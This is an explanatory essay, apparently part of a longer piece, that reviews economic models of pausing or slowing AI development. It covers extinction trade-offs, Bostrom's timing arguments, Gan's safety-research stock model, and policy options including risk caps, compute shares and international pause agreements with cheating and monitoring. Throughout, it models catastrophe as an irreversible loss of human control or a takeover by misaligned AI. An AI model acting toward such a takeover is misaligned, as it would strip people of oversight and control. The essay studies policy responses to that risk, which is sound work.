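Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how long a society should use an AI that speeds up growth but might kill everyone. Each year of use raises consumption by a rate g and carries a chance δ of ending humanity. After T years, consumption has grown by a factor of e^(gT), and the chance that people are still alive is e^(−δT). The society should stop when

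v(c) = g / δ

Here v(c) is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. Americans value a year of life at about $250,000 and consume about $40,000 a year, so v is now about 6. Another year of AI is worthwhile if the extra growth, g, is at least the expected loss of life, δ × v.

If AI raises growth to 10% a year and the yearly risk is 1%, then g/δ is 10, and the society should use AI until v has risen from 6 to 10. How long that takes depends on how fast extra consumption loses value, which economists measure with γ. Each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being if γ is 1, but only half as much as the previous doubling if γ is 2.

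| γ | Best length of use | Growth in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 years | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 years | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 years | 27% | 2% |

If today's consumption is set to 1, then when γ is 1, v equals 6 plus the natural logarithm of consumption, so consumption has to grow 55-fold before v reaches 10. When γ is 2, v equals 7 times consumption, minus 1, and reaches 10 after consumption rises by only 57%. Richer people have more to lose by dying and gain less from further growth, and a higher γ strengthens both effects.

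The yearly risk matters just as much. If it is 2% instead of 1%, g/δ falls to 5, which is below 6, so the society should not use the AI at all, whatever γ is. The recommendation changes at a risk of about 1.7% a year. Jones says he made up the 1% and 2% figures to illustrate the trade-off, so the model shows which quantities matter but is not a basis for deciding whether to stop.

It also suggests why people might disagree about the same delay. With γ at 2, someone who consumes half the American average has a v of 2.5 and would accept a yearly risk of up to 4% for this growth. Someone who consumes twice the average has a v of 13 and would accept less than 0.8%.

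In the journal article *The AI Dilemma* (2024), Jones finds that much larger risks could be acceptable if AI also helped people live longer, because extra years of life do not lose value the way extra consumption does.

In this simple model, a year of AI use is equally dangerous whenever it happens, so nobody learns anything by waiting. The model can therefore justify stopping AI but not pausing it. Tom Houlden added pauses to the model in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, an extension written for effective altruists. In August 2025 he reported an error in the code for his pause results. With the corrected code, some pause is best in some cases.

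A society can also spend money on AI safety without pausing AI development. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the value that American policymakers place on a life, roughly $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's output per head. Spread over 20 years, that would justify spending about 5% of national income a year if the spending removed the whole risk, and half as much if it removed half. For comparison, the United States gave up about 4% of its income during the Covid-19 pandemic to reduce a mortality risk of about 0.3%. In most of Jones's scenarios, spending at least 1% of national income a year is worthwhile even without counting future generations. A pause therefore makes sense only if it removes risk at a lower cost than this spending would, or removes risk that spending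 can't.

### Whose lives count?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has reached very different conclusions about delay depending on which people he counted. In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), he counted everyone who could ever live. He estimated that the galaxies in our local supercluster could support about 10^23 people at a time, so every second of delay in settling them loses the potential for about 10^14 lives. Extinction would lose far more, because those galaxies will last for billions of years and a delay wastes only a tiny fraction of what they could support. If they last a billion years, reducing extinction risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of 10 million years, which is 1% of that time.

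By the same arithmetic, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by one in a billion. This result assumes that people who may never exist count as much as people alive now, and that the future is not discounted. At a 3% discount rate, almost all the value lies in the next two centuries, and the required reduction is again up to 3 percentage points.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom counts only people who are already alive. About 170,000 people die each day, and a superintelligent AI might cure ageing and most diseases. People now have about 40 years left on average. If everyone had the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, they would have about 1,400. If p is the chance that the AI kills everyone, building it raises life expectancy when

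(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any p below about 97%. The result depends on the assumption that AI would end ageing. If AI only doubled remaining life expectancy to 80 years, p would have to be below 50%.

The inequality compares building the AI now with never building it, so it doesn't account for the chance that the AI may become safer during a delay. About 0.75% of the world's population dies each year. If people who are alive when safe AI arrives will live for a very long time, another year of waiting is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a safe outcome by more than 0.75% of its current level. When that chance is 80%, the year has to reduce the risk by more than 0.6 percentage points. Bostrom's own models add discounting, quality of life and several phases of safety work. He concludes that for many inputs it is best to develop the AI quickly and then pause briefly before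 using it fully.

The required reduction is about six million times larger in this calculation than in the 2003 one. Most of the difference comes from whether to count people who do not yet exist, a moral question that evidence about AI cannot settle. But a reduction of 0.6 percentage points in a year is still modest if the risk is high and safety research works at all well.

### When waiting brings news of harm

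Acemoglu and Todd Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model a society that does not know whether a new technology is harmful or, if it is, when the harm will appear. Each year without harm makes the society more confident that the technology is safe. If harm does appear, some industries can go back to the old technology but others cannot. Jones cites an early version of the paper for the result that adoption should be slower when such costs are partly irreversible.

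A version with one industry shows how this works. Let the new technology produce N a year, growing at rate g, and the old one a constant O. Let μ be the current probability that the new technology is harmful, λ the yearly rate at which harm would then appear, and η the chance that the industry could not switch back. If harm appears, it costs D times the technology's output every year. With a discount rate of r, the industry should adopt once

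N − O ≥ μλη × [O/r + (D − 1)N/(r − g)]

The left side is what the industry gains this year. The right side is the chance of getting stuck this year, multiplied by the value the industry would then lose.

If D is above 1, the harm exceeds everything the technology produces, and faster growth makes being stuck with it worse. Suppose the new technology starts 10% more productive than the old one and has a 20% chance of being harmful, with λ = 10%, η = 0.5, D = 1.5 and r = 5%. If the new technology grows by 2% a year, the industry should adopt it after about six years. If it grows by 4%, the industry should wait nearly eight years, even though it gives up more each year by waiting. If D is 0.5 instead, the industry should adopt immediately at either growth rate, because it would lose little or nothing by getting stuck.

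In the full model, industries should adopt AI gradually, and those where the damage would be small or reversible can adopt it first. A company that does not pay for the damage it causes will adopt too early, and a rule that treats every industry alike only partly corrects this. This supports temporarily restricting particular uses of AI more strongly than it supports slowing AI development.

Like the Golden Rice model, this model assumes that news arrives even if nobody is looking for it. It also assumes that someone is left to respond after the harm appears. If a catastrophe would end human control, people would have to learn about the danger beforehand, from research.

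### Safety knowledge as a stock

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a single AI company that divides its computing power between serving customers, developing more capable AI and researching safety. The modelled period starts when AI can do all of the company's programming and ends when AI outperforms top human experts at almost every mental task. The catastrophe in the model is an irreversible loss of human control.

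The hazard, λ, is the chance per month that the catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet:

λ = [h(F) + k(F) × speed] × e^(−S)

F is the capability of the company's best model, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. The term h(F) is the danger of using a model of that capability, which accrues every month. The term k(F) is the danger of training a stronger model, which depends on how far capability advances. Spreading the same advance over more months therefore leaves the training danger unchanged but adds months of using a dangerous model.

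S is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding 0.69 to S halves the hazard of every later model, so early research still reduces the risk as models become stronger. If H is the total hazard over the whole period, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

The main inputs are judgments by the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts AI progress. In its worked example, a company at full speed takes 18 months and has a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe, which corresponds to an H of 1.386. If outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it, the chance would fall to 40%. Gan treats this drop as the effect of a 12-month pause at the start and calculates that, to produce it, a month of safety research at the usual effort must remove 8.3% of all later hazard. The 8.3% figure is derived from the AI Futures Project's opinion about the 40%, not from observation.

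Other estimates of the danger are much lower. Gan cites the forecasting group Samotsvety, which put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%, and surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5–10%. Gan says he used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and to write the code, and that he checked all of its output.

### What a month of pause is worth

In the simplest version of the model, the company pauses and then continues exactly as it would have done. A short pause then removes this much hazard per month:

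value of a month = mA − w

Here m is the safety knowledge that a month of research adds, A is the hazard still ahead, and w is the danger of running the current model for another month. At the start, m is 0.0861, A is 1.386 and w is 0.00235, so the value is 0.117. One month of pause lowers H from 1.386 to about 1.27 and the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 72%. Later months add slightly less because less hazard remains. A twelve-month pause lowers the chance to 40%, as the inputs require.

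A pause becomes less valuable as the company advances, and from about month 16 it adds risk. By then the current model is already dangerous to run, and little hazard remains for new knowledge to reduce. At full speed, three quarters of the danger falls in the last three months. A company that moved the computing power it uses for development into safety research would learn about twice as fast. The first month of its pause would be worth 0.255, and pausing would be worthwhile until month 16.7.

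The result depends on m, the productivity of research. If research were half as productive and the full-speed risk were still 75%, the first month of the pause would lower the risk to about 73.5%. If research produced no useful knowledge, m would be zero and the pause would only add exposure. People also learned little from the Philippine ban on Golden Rice, but in Gan's model waiting is itself dangerous because the existing AI keeps running.

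### Learning first

Gan then asks whether a regulator can promise both a ceiling on monthly risk and a limit on delay. The ceiling is a hazard of 0.0492 a month, or about 1.6% for each of three companies, and the limit is that no level of capability may arrive more than 12 months late. Without any safety knowledge, the final model's hazard would be 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling, so the company needs enough knowledge to halve the hazard 5.8 times. One halving takes 2.9 months with all its computing power in safety research, so the company needs at least 17.2 of the 30 months it has. If safety research is less than 0.57 times as productive as the AI Futures Project's judgment implies, no policy can meet both limits.

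One policy that can keep them is to learn first. The company puts all its computing power into safety research for a year, then develops AI at the original pace, a year late. Its computing power quadruples in that year, so development needs only one eighth of the total instead of half, and the remaining seven eighths go to safety research.

Both promises hold under this policy if research is at least 0.69 times as productive as assumed. At that level, called the productivity bound, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 2% if research is as productive as assumed. The usual comparison of 8% with 75% at full speed slightly understates the policy's benefit, because the 75% is calculated at the assumed productivity, and full speed would be more dangerous if research were less productive.

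Customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years. They lose all of it over the first two years, because the company serves nobody until month 30. The five-year loss is smaller because most of the value comes late, when models are much better and computing power is far more plentiful. If AI took 36 months to develop instead of 18, the five-year loss would be 43%.

The company loses fewer services if the regulator can be sure that research is as productive as assumed. The company then needs only 7.5 months of learning and can serve some customers once development resumes. It loses 4.1% of five-year services and about half of two-year services, and the chance of catastrophe is 8%. Better evidence about safety research would therefore reduce the services lost to a delay, as well as showing whether it works.

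Gan does not combine the lost services with the lower risk, but a rough comparison is possible. If a catastrophe ends all services, full speed delivers slightly more than a quarter of its five-year value on average. The learn-first policy delivers 87% of that value with a 92% chance of survival, or about 80% on average, so it is about three times as good even if only services matter. If the risk at full speed were only 5%, the policy would lose more services than it saved, and supporters would have to justify it by the value of human lives and control.

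### Ways to slow a company down

The AI Futures Project lists four ways to slow a leading company. A temporary pause could stop improvements and leave all computing power for customers. The government could set minimum shares of computing power, for example 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research. The government could also make companies use older models, say nine months old, for their AI research. Or it could cap each company's risk at, for example, 1% a month, as judged by outside assessors.

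Gan compares these options after adjusting each one to delay AI by up to a year, and adds a pause during which the computing power used for AI development goes to safety research. The table shows how many percentage points each option changes the chance of catastrophe from a baseline of 75%.

| Option | If safety research is as productive as assumed | If it teaches nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Pause, all computing for customers | 12 lower | 4 lower |
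| Pause, development computing moved to safety | 55 lower | 5 lower |
| Minimum shares for customers and safety | 59 lower | 5 higher |
| Older models for AI research | 7 lower | 17 higher |
| Cap on monthly risk | 11 lower | Final model can't meet the cap |

The options that put much more computing power into safety research early reduce the risk most. A cap on monthly risk can increase total risk. If research is a quarter as productive as assumed, the cap delays AI by 52 months and raises the chance of catastrophe by 20 percentage points, because the company spends so long running dangerous models.

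An early pause helps a little even when research produces no new knowledge, because the company has more computing power when it resumes and passes through the dangerous levels faster. Critics of pauses fear that this unused computing power, which they call an "overhang", will cause a sudden jump in capability afterwards. Gan assumes that the danger of an advance does not depend on its speed and acknowledges that a pause could backfire if faster advances are more dangerous.

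### Rivals may catch up

If one country slows its companies, another could take the lead. The AI Futures Project estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead and that its closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, explains the difference by copying. A follower makes much of its progress by learning from the leader, and it has less to copy as it gets closer. If copying closes a share s of the gap each month, and the follower initially gains u times as much from copying as from its own research, it catches up in

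ln(1 + u) / s months

With a six-month lead, s at 13.3% and u at 3.9, this means the leader can pause on its own for about 12 months. If it spends that time on safety research, the chance that either country causes a catastrophe falls from 80% to 29%.

This reply to the objection assumes that the first country to finish also ends the danger from the other's AI. If the follower's AI remains dangerous, the same pause lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 99% to 94%. Some rules also backfire when a rival is racing. The risk cap raises the worldwide chance of catastrophe from 80% to 97% because it slows the leader late, when models are very dangerous and the follower can catch up.

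If both countries agreed to pause for 24 months, the chance would fall to 7%, under the same assumption about the first to finish. But each would be tempted to continue in secret. Because computing power keeps growing during the pause, a follower that starts cheating later catches up faster. It needs 12 months if it cheats from the start, 8.6 if it starts after a year, and 5.7 if it starts after two. Inspectors therefore have less time to detect cheating that begins later.

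Gan uses invented payoffs to calculate how long such an agreement could last. Each country gets 2.5 from cooperating, 1.0 from a race and 3.2 from cheating successfully. If inspectors find cheating at a rate of m per month and have w months to do so, they succeed with probability 1 − e^(−mw). Cheating does not pay if

m ≥ ln(2.2/1.5) / w = 0.383 / w

Monitoring costs each country 27 times m. Neither country will pay more than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating instead of racing, so m can be at most 0.0556. Both conditions hold only if w is at least 6.9 months, which is true until month 18.9 of a planned 36-month pause.

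| Change to the example | Last month in which both would cooperate |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Both do the same amount of verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never |
| Countries are equal, and 12 months' progress is a decisive lead | 12.4 |

The dates depend on the payoffs, so they are not forecasts. But the window for catching a cheat would shrink under any payoffs as long as computing power keeps growing, though more slowly if the agreement also limited new chips. The AI Futures Project's "Plan A" has the United States and China pause from 2035 to 2040, longer than any of the agreements in the table. That pause would need much cheaper monitoring, or greater gains from cooperation, than the example assumes. Even where the agreement holds, a country that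 cheated would succeed 68% of the time at the minimum level of monitoring. It refrains only because the gamble is no better than cooperating.

The example may also make cheating look more dangerous than it is. If the follower cheated from the first day and the leader waited the full 36 months, the follower would overtake the leader for a time, but the leader would still finish first. The fear of a rival is therefore most justified if a temporary lead could do lasting damage, for example through cyberattacks.

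### A pause may become permanent

Officials who would be blamed for a catastrophe after a pause ends may keep extending it, much as Europe kept its restrictions on GM crops. In the formula at the start of this section, a one-year delay reduces AI's benefits by about 3%. If there is a 10% chance that the pause never ends, the average loss is nearly 13%.

How much this matters depends on the size of B relative to A. If everything people already have is worth nine times AI's benefits and the risk at full speed is 75%, even a permanent halt is better than full speed. If the risk is instead 5% and a year's pause cuts it to about 2%, the pause is worthwhile unless it has more than roughly a one-in-three chance of becoming permanent. If AI would give people another 1,360 years of life, as in Bostrom's example, a permanent halt loses almost everything, and even a small chance of one is a strong argument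 against pausing. A permanent halt would also be a disaster by Bostrom's 2003 reasoning, because humanity would never settle those galaxies.

A law could set an end date and require a new vote to extend the pause. Gan's 12-month limit on any delay serves the same purpose, although a later government could change it. Competition also makes a permanent pause less likely. The training pauses that OpenAI and Anthropic completed in 2026 lasted weeks, and in the agreement model the countries stop cooperating too early. A permanent pause is more plausible if one government controls most of the necessary chips, or if voters come to see AI the way German voters saw nuclear power.

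### Safety research may need stronger models

Researchers may learn little about the dangers of advanced AI from today's weaker models, so an early pause could use up the available time before useful work is possible. Bostrom prefers a short pause late in development partly for this reason. Dario Amodei argues that current models already make safety research far more productive than it was a few years ago. That supports pausing now, but it also suggests the next models would help even more.

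Gan tests this with a 12-month pause in which the company moves its development computing into safety research. He considers two changes to the model. In the first, research becomes three times as productive by the end of development. In the second, half of what researchers learn at the start of development no longer applies by the end. With either change alone, the best time to pause is still at or very near the start. With both, it is best to begin the pause at month 9.2, which lowers the chance of catastrophe to 27%, compared with 30% for an immediate pause. If development takes 36 months, waiting for the best date lowers the chance by about 6 percentage points instead of 3.

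In these examples, pausing too early therefore loses a few points, while pausing too late can leave people worse off than not pausing. The best date would also be hard to recognise. At full speed, the models are only halfway to their final capability in month 15, about a month before a pause starts to add risk, and a regulator would not know in advance how long development would take. A company could reduce the problem by doing safety research throughout and saving the longer pause for when its models become much more useful for that research. But if the hazard has already passed the regulator's ceiling by then, the pause comes too late to keep the promise to stay below it.
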